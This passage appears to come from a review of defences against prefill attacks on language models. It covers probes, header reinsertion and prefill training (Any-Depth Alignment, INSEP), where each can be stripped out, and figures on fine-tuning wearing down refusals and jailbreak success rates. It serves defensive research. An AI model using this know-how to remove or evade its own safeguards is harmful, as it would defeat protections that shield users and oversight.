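All of these checks except the twin's training are part of the software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this and describes its method as most realistic where the operator controls the whole system. The probe also needs access to activations, so an outside developer who builds on a hosted model can use only the version that reinserts the header, and only if the service allows it.

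Hosted services that reject prefills can still benefit from these checks, because jailbreak prompts can lead a model to write a harmful beginning itself. The checks may also help companies that let customers train their models further. Fifty steps of harmless training cut the refusal rate of a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B from 90% to 10% when it was given a 100-token prefill. The probe still stopped more than 99% of these prefill attacks after 1,000 steps. It was less reliable against one kind of jailbreak prompt, which succeeded 34% of the time after 100 steps and 42% after 200.

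For a downloaded model, any protection has to be in the weights. Another defence had been vulnerable to supplied openings, and *INSEP* reports that adding prefill training to it substantially reduced the harmful answers those openings produced. This protection remains when someone changes the software, but further training or direct editing of the weights can still remove it.
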